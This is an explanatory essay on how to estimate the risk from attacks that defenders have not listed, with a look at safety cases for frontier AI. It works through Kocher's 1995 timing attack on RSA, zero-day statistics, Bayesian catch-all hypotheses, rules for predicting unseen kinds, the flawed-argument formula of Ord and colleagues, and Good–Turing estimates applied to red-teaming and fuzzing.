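# How to estimate the risk from attacks no defender has thought of

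## What is an unimagined attack, and why does it matter to a risk estimate?

An unimagined attack is a way of breaking a system that the defenders had not thought of when they judged the system safe. Security assessors list who might attack and how, examine each entry by testing or argument, and then judge how likely serious harm is, sometimes as a number. That judgement doesn't account for attacks missing from the list, even those that could add a good deal to the harm. This is an old problem in computer security and cryptography, and developers of advanced AI models face it too when they have to explain why a system is safe enough to release.

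An attack channel is any route by which an adversary can make a system do what its defenders meant to prevent. NIST, the US standards institute, defines an attack surface in its glossary as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. A threat model is a statement of who may attack, with what means, and by which channels. Most threat models carry a completeness claim, usually unstated, that the list contains every channel that matters.

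Defenders check their threat models by attacking themselves. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system, but the term covers very different exercises. The entry *penetration testing* in the glossary of ATIS, a telecommunications standards body, lists three official definitions. One limits the test to confirming whether known vulnerabilities are exploitable in practice. Another lets the testers use source code and circuit diagrams and holds them only to the constraints on ordinary users. A red team plays the adversary more broadly. NIST's entry *red team* describes a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation.

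NIST's entry *zero day attack* defines the term as an attack that exploits a previously unknown flaw in hardware, firmware or software. Google's threat analysts use a slightly different test, which is whether someone exploited the flaw before a patch was public. Both definitions concern an individual flaw, whether or not that type of flaw was already known.

The results of all this checking often go into a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step in that argument, such as that the testers worked on an older version of the software. The possibility of an unlisted attack is an awkward defeater because it casts doubt on the completeness claim, but nobody can say what the attack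 would be.

### New instances and new kinds

Most attacks that surprise defenders are new instances, which exploit an unknown flaw of a familiar type. A new kind is a type of attack that no defender has listed. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) distinguishes a flaw in a product, such as a word processor, from the flaw's category, such as the buffer overflow (a program writing past the end of the memory set aside for it). Security workers keep a public catalogue of such categories.

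The public record of zero-days consists almost entirely of new instances of known kinds of attack. Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, reviewed the 58 zero-days that defenders detected in use that year. Thirty-nine were memory corruption bugs, the standard way into software for decades, and only two of the 58 struck Stone's team at Google as novel. Even those two may not be new kinds. One was novel for the sophistication of its exploit, but it relied on a classic integer overflow. The other escaped from a sandbox (a walled-off area for untrusted code) using only logic errors, which is rare but not unheard of. For 2022, Google (2023) counted 17 variants of previously reported flaws among 41 zero-days. The pattern has lasted. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, tracked 90 zero-days from 2025, attributed roughly 35 percent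 to memory corruption, and saw known problems persisting in that year's flaws.

The figures are weak evidence that new kinds are rare or that the risk from them is small. They count only what defenders detected, and Stone says nobody knows what share goes undetected. Analysts presumably recognise a familiar exploit more easily than an unfamiliar one, so the record probably undercounts unfamiliar ones. Stone also explains the lack of novelty by noting that attackers were succeeding with public methods and had no need to pay to invent others. If so, the figure of two in 58 reflects how well the old methods still worked in 2021 and is little guide to how many kinds remain undiscovered. Attackers facing better defences would have a reason to look for them.

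New kinds of attack are also harder to search for than new instances of a known kind. Someone hunting for another buffer overflow knows what one looks like and can build a tool to find it, so a long search that finds nothing is some evidence that few remain. No such description exists for a new kind. Spring argues that the supply of undiscovered flaws in deployed software is practically unlimited, and even that pessimistic analysis excludes design flaws, where software works exactly as its makers implemented it but still does the wrong thing. A new kind of attack can also expose many unrelated products on the same day, while a new instance usually affects only one.

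### Kocher's timing attacks

On 11 December 1995 Paul Kocher, a 22-year-old security consultant with a biology degree, announced that he could recover secret keys by timing the computers that used them, and he published the full paper in 1996. The targets included RSA, the best-known public-key cipher, in which anyone can encrypt with a public number but only the holder of a private number can decrypt. Kocher's method took minutes on a PC, while the prevailing assumption, as Markoff (1995) reported in *Secure Digital Transactions Just Got a Little Less Secure*, was that breaking such a cipher would take a supercomputer months or even years.

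Kelsey, Schneier and colleagues explain in *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers* that a cipher can be viewed as a mathematical function from inputs to outputs or as a concrete device or program that computes the function. Codebreakers had traditionally studied only the function. This was reasonable, because a weakness there would carry over to every implementation, but it left the implementations themselves unexamined.

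Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* starts from the central operation of RSA decryption, y^x mod n, which raises the incoming number y to a secret power x and keeps the remainder after dividing by the public number n. The simplest program goes through x one binary digit at a time. At each step, it multiplies a running value by y only if the digit is 1, then squares the result whatever the digit is. The time each multiplication takes varies slightly with the numbers involved.

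The attacker knows y and n for many messages and has measured the total time for each. Suppose the attacker already has the first few digits of x. They can then repeat the victim's computation up to that point, guess the next digit, and work out how long the next step should have taken for each message under that guess. They subtract the predicted times from the measured totals. A correct guess takes out a real source of variation, so the remaining times bunch more closely together. A wrong guess subtracts what amounts to random noise, and they spread out. If x has w digits and the attacker has the first b of them right, the variance left over is

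Var(e) + (w − b) · Var(t)

where t is the time for one step and e is the measurement error. Each correctly reproduced step lowers the variance by Var(t), and each step after a mistake raises it by the same amount. Mistakes therefore reveal themselves, and the attacker can go back and try the other digit. The same timings serve for the whole key.

Kocher tested the statistical method on a 120-MHz Pentium with a 512-bit modulus and a 256-bit exponent. A single multiplication took about 1,168 microseconds, with a standard deviation of only 12 microseconds. With 250 timings, comparing variances should in theory pick the correct guess over a wrong one about 84 percent of the time, and in the trials it did so 88.5 percent of the time. The attacker had to do roughly four times as much computation as the victim.

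The threat model gave the adversary the public key, the messages and an enormous amount of computing power, but no way to time the computation. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) describes the general assumption that a device handling secrets exposes nothing beyond its specified inputs and outputs. *Physically Observable Cryptography* (Micali and Reyzin, 2004) explains that cryptographic theory had dealt only with abstract computation, so it could offer no protection against what a physical computation leaks.

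More work on the listed attacks would not have revealed the timing attack. The main listed attack on RSA was factoring n, and a factoring method works from n alone, so improving one never involves measuring how long the victim's machine takes. Running time isn't a property of the function RSA computes, since two programs can compute the same function and leak quite different amounts. A longer key, the usual remedy for progress in factoring, does little against timing, because the number of timings an attacker needs grows only in proportion to the length of the exponent. The defenders could have spent another decade gathering sound evidence that RSA resisted factoring, and grown more confident while remaining just as exposed to timing attacks.

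Some researchers had already imagined attacks of this kind. Cipher's *Timing Channel Threatens RSA Security* (1995), a notice in a newsletter for security researchers, said that timing channels had worried researchers for years, but that most vendors and many security specialists dismissed them as insignificant. Kaliski's *Timing Attacks on Cryptosystems* (January 1996), a bulletin from RSA's own laboratory, agreed that the concept was old. Earlier attacks had recovered only part of a key or had needed timings of the individual steps. In the discussion under Kocher's *Announce* (1995), the Usenet post that released the draft, a computer science student named Markus Kuhn wrote that someone had used a timing attack on a European pay-TV smart card about a year before. News of it had reached a specialist mailing list but never the scientific literature.

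"Unlisted" therefore has to mean missing from a particular analysis. Part of the unlisted risk comes from attacks that somebody else already knows, and a defender can reduce that part by asking around. The size of the leak was also a surprise, because intuition suggested, as Kocher's paper notes, that timing would reveal only a little, such as how many 1s the key contains. Bruce Schneier, who wrote a standard textbook, told Markoff that the idea seemed obvious once one had read the paper.

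Related attacks followed quickly once the idea was public. The day after the announcement, another participant in the Usenet thread proposed measuring the current flowing into a chip's power pins. Kocher and colleagues later developed power measurement into a general method, which researchers have since used against hundreds of devices. The defence against timing attacks adapted an existing technique called blinding, which multiplies the input by a secret random number before the computation and corrects the result afterwards. Blinding adds only about four multiplications to each operation, so the extra computation hardly explains why RSA software lacked it.

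A list can mislead even if it includes the new kind of attack. Kelsey and colleagues describe leaks so weakly related to any single bit of a cipher's internal state that a device could pass a straightforward test for power analysis and still be vulnerable to their attacks.

### Listed and unlisted risk

The split that matters for an estimate is

total risk = listed risk + unlisted risk

where risk means expected harm, listed risk is the harm expected through the attack channels an analysis names, and unlisted risk is the harm expected through all the others. An attack that chains a listed flaw to an unlisted one belongs in the second term, since the analysis did not account for it. The second term breaks down further:

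unlisted risk = P(a usable channel exists) × P(an adversary finds and uses it, if it exists) × P(the harm is not contained, if they use it) × size of the harm

Because each probability is conditional on the one before, the product does not assume that the factors are independent.

Kocher's case shows how differently the three probabilities can behave. In hindsight, the first was 1 for very many systems, though not all. Kaliski noted that offline signing was safe because no outsider could time it, and that the Diffie-Hellman code in RSA's toolkit was safe because it used a fresh exponent on every call. The second probability rose sharply in December 1995, although the systems hadn't changed, and experts disagreed about how much it rose. Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, thought the attack was hard to mount, and Martin Hellman guessed that it would pose no threat in about 99 percent of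 cases. The pay-TV card is the best example of the third probability. Its manufacturer replaced both the key and the secret algorithm in the next generation of cards, and by Kuhn's account the attack was then of only academic interest.

An adversary differs from an accident mainly in the second factor. Whether a beam cracks doesn't depend on whether an inspector checked it, so an inspector who has checked 95 percent of the beams can reasonably expect about 5 percent of the cracks to be in the rest. Attackers choose where to attack, and as Kelsey and colleagues put it, "In real-world systems, attackers cheat." When browsers gained stronger defences, Google saw many attackers move to exploits that need no click from the victim and usually target other components. Charrier and colleagues found that just over half of the zero-day exploitation they could attribute to state espionage groups targeted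 security appliances and devices on the edge of a network, most of which cannot run the usual detection software. The chance that someone finds a channel is therefore likely to be highest where defenders checked least, and the untested 5 percent may draw most of the attacks.

The second term can easily dominate the estimate. In an illustrative safety case for an AI model, Buhl and colleagues set the limit of acceptable risk at a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least a thousand people. Suppose, with invented figures, that the listed channels come to 1 in 100 million. That leaves 9 in 100 million for everything else. If the assessors put the chance that a usable unlisted channel exists at 50%, the other two probabilities multiplied together must stay below 18 in 100 million per year, or the total risk exceeds the limit. Cutting the listed risk by another factor of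 ten would free up less than a tenth of the limit. This result depends heavily on the 50% figure, and it is fair to ask whether a number like that means anything.

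## Can something nobody can describe be given a probability?

### The catch-all hypothesis

The 50% chance of a usable unlisted channel was invented, and it isn't obvious where assessors would get a real figure. Normally they would use Bayes's theorem, starting with a probability for each hypothesis (its prior) and raising or lowering it according to how strongly that hypothesis predicted the evidence (its likelihood). The calculation only works if the hypotheses cover every possibility, so philosophers complete the list with a catch-all. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* defines the catch-all, following a 1970 essay by the philosopher Abner Shimony, as the hypothesis that all the available theories are false.

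With named hypotheses H₁ to Hₙ, a catch-all C and evidence E, the theorem reads

P(H₁ | E) = P(E | H₁) P(H₁) / [P(E | H₁) P(H₁) + … + P(E | Hₙ) P(Hₙ) + P(E | C) P(C)]

An analyst can at least roughly estimate the terms for the named hypotheses. For example, if the attacker is guessing passwords, there should be a burst of failed logins. But "something else" doesn't imply any particular evidence. Its likelihood, P(E | C), is an average over all the attacks nobody has thought of, weighted by how probable each one is, and an analyst can't calculate that average without a list of those attacks.

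Suppose testers spend six months looking for an unlisted channel and find none. If there is no such channel, that result was certain. If there is one, the result depends on how good the testers are at finding things of that sort. Starting from a 50% probability that a channel exists, the assessors would go down to 9% if the testers had a 90% chance of finding it. They would go down only to 33% if the testers had a 50% chance, and would stay at 50% if the testers had no chance. So the assessors can defend almost any figure up to 50% by making a suitable assumption about how likely the testers were to find an attack that nobody can describe.

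In a discussion published in 1962, statisticians debated whether unspecified hypotheses can be given a probability. Part of it appears in Error Statistics' blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2017). Dennis Lindley was content to set aside a probability ε for other hypotheses, since the calculations for the named ones work as before within the remaining 1 − ε. George Barnard replied that ε could be anything up to 1, and that "Choice of letter has an emotional significance"; mathematicians use ε for quantities they expect to be tiny. He also thought that probabilities from two experiments with unspecified alternatives could not be compared. An earlier post, Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015), includes a more accommodating view from the same discussion, that "something else" can be included as a hypothesis if you can honestly say it is rather improbable. Assessors of a new system usually can't say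 this about unknown attacks, because they are still trying to find out how probable those attacks are.

Under Lindley's position, evidence can still show that stolen passwords are a bigger threat than stolen laptops, because the ratio between the probabilities of two named hypotheses depends only on their own priors and likelihoods. But evidence can't show how much of the total risk the two account for together, and a limit on total risk depends on that share.

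### Rules for unseen kinds

Another approach is to estimate how likely it is that the next thing will be new, without describing it. A naturalist in unfamiliar country who has never imagined a giant panda has no probability for seeing one, but can still have a probability that the next animal will belong to a species not yet in the notebook. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, worked out what such a probability should look like, starting from a rule that the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838.

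De Morgan was extending a rule of Laplace's for the case where all t possible kinds are known in advance. If N observations include nⱼ of kind j, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (nⱼ + 1)/(N + t) that the next will be of kind j. De Morgan added one more slot, for kinds that had not yet turned up:

P(the next is of kind j) = (nⱼ + 1)/(N + t + 1)

P(the next is of a new kind) = 1/(N + t + 1)

For an organisation that has recorded 20 break-ins of 5 kinds, the chance that the next one will be of a new kind comes to 1/(20 + 5 + 1), or about 4%.

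Zabell shows that drawing balls from an urn produces these probabilities. The urn starts with one black ball and a ball of a different colour for each known kind. Whoever draws a coloured ball puts it back with another of the same colour, and whoever draws the black ball puts it back with a ball of a new colour. There is only ever one black ball, so new colours become rarer as the urn fills. Giving the black ball a weight θ above or below 1 makes new colours more or less likely throughout. If no kinds were known at the start, the chance of a new one after N draws is θ/(N + θ).

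De Morgan never gave a clear reason for the rule. In his justification, Zabell assumes that two records are equally probable if they contain the same number of kinds seen once, the same number seen twice, and so on, regardless of which kinds they are or the order in which they appeared. Combining this assumption with a standard way of expressing ignorance about how common each kind is gives θ/(N + θ), which matches De Morgan's rule when θ is 1 and t is 0.

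The two men counted t differently, however. De Morgan took it as the number of kinds seen so far. Zabell prefers the number known before the counting began, which would make the answer in the example 1/21 if that number was zero. The gap between 3.8% and 4.8% hardly matters, but the rules behave quite differently when the variety in the record changes. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, discusses a more general rule in which past novelty makes future novelty more likely. If k is the number of kinds seen so far,

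P(the next is of a new kind) = (αk + θ)/(N + θ)

where α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much each past surprise counts. Here is the chance of a new kind under four versions, for three records of 20 break-ins each:

| Rule | All of 1 kind | 5 kinds | 20 kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| De Morgan, t = kinds seen so far | 4.5% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Zabell, θ = 1, no kinds known beforehand | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
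| Zabell, θ = 5, no kinds known beforehand | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Schipper, α = 0.5, θ = 1 | 7% | 17% | 52% |

De Morgan's own way of counting gets the last column backwards. If all 20 break-ins were of different kinds, most people would expect the next to be different again, but his rule makes that less likely than if all 20 had been the same. Only the bottom row moves in the sensible direction, but α = 0.5 was an arbitrary choice, and the record alone doesn't determine the value. Schipper treats α and θ as descriptions of a person's beliefs and shows how to recover them from the bets that person would accept. The resulting probability is meaningful in the sense that somebody could hold it and act on it consistently, but it isn't necessarily accurate.

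The symmetry assumption also fits attackers poorly. Schipper explains it as the idea that every draw happens in a similar way, so a known kind followed by a new one is as likely as the reverse. Attackers stop using methods that defenders have blocked, and one published discovery can set off a run of related ones, as Kocher's did. The estimate also depends on how the analyst sorts attacks into kinds. If a second analyst sorts the same 20 break-ins into 12 kinds instead of 5, the bottom rule gives 33% instead of 17%.

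The record of past break-ins holds some information about kinds of attack not yet seen. Alan Turing realised during the Second World War that the number of kinds seen exactly once, exactly twice and so on is evidence about what is still unseen, an insight behind what statisticians now call Good–Turing estimation. But even a perfect rule of this type would only give the share of future break-ins that will be of a new kind. Assessors would still need to know how many break-ins to expect and how much harm a new kind would do.

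### When the list grows

Economists and philosophers have approached the problem from the other end, by asking how beliefs should change once somebody does think of a new possibility. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 that they call reverse Bayesianism. As *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it formally, for any two events E and F that a person was already aware of,

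P_after(E) / P_after(F) = P_before(E) / P_before(F)

Suppose a defender expects the next break-in to come through a stolen password (60%), a software bug (30%) or something else (10%). The defender then hears about timing attacks and assigns them a probability of 10%. Under reverse Bayesianism, the original three probabilities shrink in proportion, to 54%, 27% and 9%, so a stolen password remains twice as likely as a bug.

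Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that becoming aware of a new possibility can reasonably change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Imagine a bank in 1995 that finds a thief using its secret key. Its investigators think the only practical way to get the key is to copy it from the machine, so they put the odds at nine to one that the thief works at the bank. Then someone points out that an outsider might recover the key by timing the bank's replies. The odds on an insider should fall, perhaps a long way, even though the investigators had considered both an insider and an outsider from the start.

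Defenders of the rule can answer that the investigators became aware of timing attacks and also learned that they work, and that ordinary updating on this second fact accounts for the change. *Unforeseen Evidence* offers a more general rule that combines becoming aware of a possibility with updating on a fact. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which there is no fact to update on. I don't think this fully explains the example, since the odds should shift somewhat as soon as the investigators see that timing might work, before anyone has tried it.

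A more basic limit is that the rule only covers how to redistribute probability after a discovery, so the defender in the example still had to pick the 10% for "something else" beforehand. Karni and Vierø extended their theory in 2017 to beliefs about becoming aware of new things, but like the urn rules, it keeps those beliefs consistent without determining how strong they should be.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

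Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, get at the missing risk by a different route. When experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, the result holds only if their argument is sound. Call the catastrophe X and the soundness of the argument A. The argument is either sound or unsound, and the catastrophe could happen in both cases, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

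Rewriting each term as a conditional probability gives

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The experts' report supplies only P(X | A). Say it is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that even if it is flawed the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

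The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Even if the experts lowered their estimate to one in a trillion, the total would barely change. If these were annual figures, the total would be about ten times the limit of 1 in 10 million in Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case.

Experts are probably wrong more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received the scrutiny that top journals get, and many flawed papers never face retraction. They also distinguish three parts of an argument that can fail: the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left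 out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Kocher's timing attack exposed the same kind of failure in the model of the attacker.

Their main case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some critics feared would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. An earlier American collider had raised similar worries about an exotic form of matter, and physicists had put that risk below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument took around 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is far higher than the risk it estimated. The argument did contain a flaw. The physicists had reasoned partly from the Earth's long survival, but that is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to notice if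 the Earth had not survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the American collider had been running for five years.

Ord and colleagues calculated what level of risk from the new collider would be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. The collider has since run for years without disaster, but that was likely by everyone's estimates.

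The weak point is P(X | not A), the probability of the disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that we have "very little idea" what value to give it, and the catch-all raises the same difficulty. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, setting P(X | not A) at one in a million gives a total risk of 2 in a billion, while setting it at 10% gives 1 in 10,000. A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the safety argument for the American collider, their new bound on the risk was lower than the old one.

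Still, the formula holds up well against the obvious objections. When an estimate is one in a billion, doubt about the argument behind it can raise the estimate far more than lower it. Even someone who doubts the formula itself, and is 90% sure that the report's figure should stand, would end up at about one in 10 million, a hundred times that figure. A second, independent argument for safety does reduce the problem, because both arguments would have to fail.

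In security, A can be false because the list of attacks is incomplete. P(X | not A) is larger than it would be for a collider, because attackers look for attacks that the list omits.

### The case against numbers for adversaries

That difference leads some analysts to reject such probabilities. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) criticize a formula the US Department of Homeland Security used, which multiplies the probability of an attack by its chance of success and by its consequences. They imagine experts ranking five attacks from most to least likely. A terrorist who sees the ranking avoids the top two, which the defenders will have prepared for, and the bottom two, which probably won't work, and picks the middle one. Whatever ranking the experts produce, the terrorist's response makes it wrong. A different terrorist, unsure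 what will succeed, picks whatever the experts rated most likely to work, so a random ranking would be just as accurate as theirs.

Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because attackers do their own research. Brown and Cox suppose that attack A has a 30% chance of working and attack B a 60% chance, and that either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from each to 200,000. In a conventional analysis, the defender expects attack B and spends the whole budget defending against it. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that the attacker learns it won't and turns to A. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. A critic said that intelligence analysts already allow for what terrorists know. Brown and Cox reply in *Making Terrorism Risk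 Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot allow for knowledge they don't have.

An unlisted attack is the extreme case of this, since the attacker knows of something the defender has never conceived. But part of the argument loses its force here. A ranking defeats itself because attackers can learn from it where the defenders are looking. They can't learn that from a bare figure of 50% for "some channel we haven't listed", and whether a channel exists doesn't depend on what anyone publishes. The objection applies mainly to the chance that somebody finds and uses the channel.

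Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure, because the attack may not have happened yet. A single break-in can therefore disprove the claim that a precaution is sufficient, but nothing can disprove the claim that it is necessary. Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but this doesn't refute the claim that a stronger password is necessary, since the account could still be broken into. As a result, people keep adding defences against attacks that somebody has seen or imagined, and no evidence can justify dropping one.

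The claim "There is an attack we haven't thought of" is close to unfalsifiable, and it could justify unlimited spending. Adding a probability and a date helps a little. If assessors make many forecasts such as "a 5% chance of a serious breach through an unlisted channel within a year", and someone records the outcomes, those forecasts can be tested. Forecasts of one in a million can't be tested this way because nobody will ever collect enough cases. Herley nonetheless calls probabilistic methods "very useful in practice" where attackers face realistic limits on knowledge and money, and notes that people who do without probabilities end up making subjective judgements of plausibility anyway.

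Some security professionals in Norway have gone further and deliberately left probability out of the official method. NS 5832, a national standard published in 2014, defines security risk as the relationship between the threats to an asset and the asset's vulnerability to them. Heyerdahl (2022), in *Risk assessment without the risk?*, studied how the standard's supporters and critics reason. Supporters argue that the probability of an attack is often difficult or impossible to estimate. Including probability also turns an unlikely attack into a small risk, and supporters work in places with very little tolerance for any attack. Critics point to what a risk estimate loses without likelihood. Heyerdahl sees a dilemma, since analysts are supposed to scale and compare threats as risks, which means accepting some, and also to provide security, which means accepting none.

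### What a decision implies

The standard reply is that a decision about a safeguard implies a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose a company declines to spend $1 million a year on a safeguard that would prevent a $100 million loss from unlisted attacks. If it cares only about expected cost, it is acting as though the annual chance of that loss is below 1%. Busmundrud, Maal and colleagues (2015), in *Tilnærminger til risikovurderinger for tilsiktede uønskede handlinger*, reached a similar conclusion for the Norwegian Defence Estates Agency, which had been using both NS 5832, which omits likelihood, and an older standard that includes it. They found the two methods alike in many ways, and judged some assessment of likelihood "necessary and inevitable" even under NS 5832. They also warned that the usual alternative, a grid of likelihood against consequence, can suggest more accuracy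 than the analysts have.

The reply shows that refusing to estimate is no more cautious than estimating, but it doesn't show that the implied estimate is well founded. The company's decision implies only that the probability is on one side of 1%, and nobody may have good grounds even for that. Writing the figure down at least lets somebody notice that the same company spends heavily elsewhere on the assumption of a much higher probability.

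Brown and Cox accept that the logic of a single betting probability seems impeccable for one person deciding alone. For a decision-maker who relies on experts they recommend a compromise, which is to work with the whole set of probabilities consistent with what the defender knows and choose the action whose worst result is least bad. Carrying their figures for attacks A and B through gives these expected deaths:

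| What the attacker can test in advance | Defend only against B | Split the budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether either will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender with no idea which row applies can still see that splitting the budget limits the worst case to 144,000 deaths. But splitting results in 60,000 extra deaths if the attacker cannot test anything.

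Intervals work well when every value inside them leads to the same decision or when the worst case is bearable, but badly when they are too wide. An assessor who allows the chance of a catastrophic unlisted attack to be anything from 0 to 100% will always plan for 100%, which leads back to Herley's ratchet. Narrowing the interval takes the same sort of judgement as choosing a single figure, except that the assessor has to justify two numbers.

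Toby Ord, who helped devise the flawed-argument formula, has given a probability to something even less defined than an unlisted attack. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance that an unforeseen human-made danger causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 30. An existential catastrophe here means extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The figure is a personal judgement rather than the output of an urn model or formula, and it rests mainly on history. Scientists asked in 1930 to list the dangers of the coming century would have missed most of those in the book. That is good evidence that such lists are incomplete, but it doesn't show how often the missing dangers are fatal to a civilisation, and none has been so far. Ord warns that the book's estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, which would put this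 one anywhere from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10.

The figure is still more useful than saying that unknown dangers may be important. Ord's estimate for nuclear war is about 1 in 1,000, so he rates unforeseen dangers as a risk about thirty times greater. Someone who finds that absurd can say which of the two estimates should change, and why.

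## What can testing say about the attacks it did not find?

Ord had to rely on judgement because nobody can run the next century repeatedly to count catastrophes. People who test a computer system can repeat their attacks as often as they like, and statisticians have developed ways to use a record of attempts to draw inferences about attacks that aren't in it. Their methods produce usable numbers as long as future attacks come from the same source as the recorded ones.

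### When every attempt fails

Suppose testers attack a system 300 times and never get in. If every attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. With 95% confidence, the testers can rule out any p that makes such a run less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives 300 × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/300, or 1%. The same steps give a bound of about 3/n for any number n of failed attempts, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 95% means that a system with a success rate above 1% would pass this test less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that p is below 1%, which would depend on a prior.

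A bound of 1% per attempt offers little reassurance about a system that many people will attack. At that rate, another 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of including at least one success. To be 95% confident that a million future attempts have at most a 5% chance of producing even one break-in, testers would first need to see about 58 million attempts fail without a success.

The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the testers tried ten small variations on each of 30 ideas, and the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, they made only 30 independent attempts and the bound rises to about 10%. The system must also stay the same during and after the test, and the testers must notice when they succeed. Finally, the bound assumes that later attacks are drawn at random from the same pool as the tests. An adversary deliberately breaks this last assumption. For example,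 300 failed attempts to factor an RSA key would not have bounded the risk from timing attacks.

### Counting the kinds seen only once

When some attacks succeed, testers can learn more because they can see how often each kind of attack recurs. Good–Turing estimation uses these counts to estimate the missing mass, the total probability of all the kinds that have not yet appeared.

Suppose a red team has recorded 500 successful attacks, 12 of which are each the only one of their kind. If we treat one of the 500, chosen at random, as if it hadn't happened yet, the chance that it would be of a new kind compared with the other 499 is 12/500, or 2.4%. If the 501st success comes from the same source as the first 500, its chance of being of a new kind should be about the same.

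The algebra is short. Let each success be of kind i with probability pᵢ. After n successes, kind i is still missing with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Kind i appears exactly once with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of singletons (kinds seen once), written f₁. Dividing by n gives

E[f₁]/n = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

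This is the expected missing mass after n − 1 successes instead of n, and with 500 successes the difference hardly matters. The derivation doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist or how common any of them is. Unlike with the urn rules, the analyst doesn't have to choose α or θ.

The estimate is noisy when there are few singletons. If chance had produced 8 or 16 of them instead of 12, the estimate would have been 1.6% or 3.2%. It fails on very short records, giving 100% for 20 break-ins of 20 different kinds and zero for 20 of the same kind. It also can't show whether the missing 2.4% is made up of 24 kinds with a probability of 0.1% each or 2,400 kinds with 0.001% each.

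For security, the bigger problem is that the pᵢ are specific to a particular group of attackers at a particular time. Among attackers who had never thought of timing a computer, the probability of a timing attack was zero, so it contributed nothing to either sum. That probability jumped when Kocher published the attack, and a count of singletons from the month before could not have predicted the jump.

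### Fuzzing as a survey of species

*Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), by the software researcher Marcel Böhme, describes his meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices. A fuzzer is a program that generates huge numbers of inputs, runs software on them and checks for crashes or other signs of a flaw. The certification scheme didn't specify how much testing was enough or how much risk could remain, so individual researchers decided from experience when to stop.

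Böhme's *STADS* (2018), short for "software testing as species discovery", applies to fuzzing the statistics that ecologists use to survey species. It treats each input as an animal whose species is the path it takes through the program's code, together with whether it causes a crash. If the fuzzer hasn't caused any crashes yet, the first input that does will belong to a new species. The chance that the next input belongs to a new species is therefore an upper bound on the chance that it causes a crash.

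Böhme ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, for a week on an image-reading library found in many browsers. After 12 hours AFL had generated 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path is therefore 447 in 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

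Ecologists can also estimate how many species exist in total. If S species have appeared, f₁ of them once and f₂ of them twice, a common estimate is

total ≈ S + f₁²/(2f₂)

Böhme's counts give an estimated total of about 6,370 paths at 12 hours and about 5,200 at 24 hours. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total was 5,408. So the 12-hour estimate was probably about a fifth too high, and the 24-hour estimate was certainly too low.

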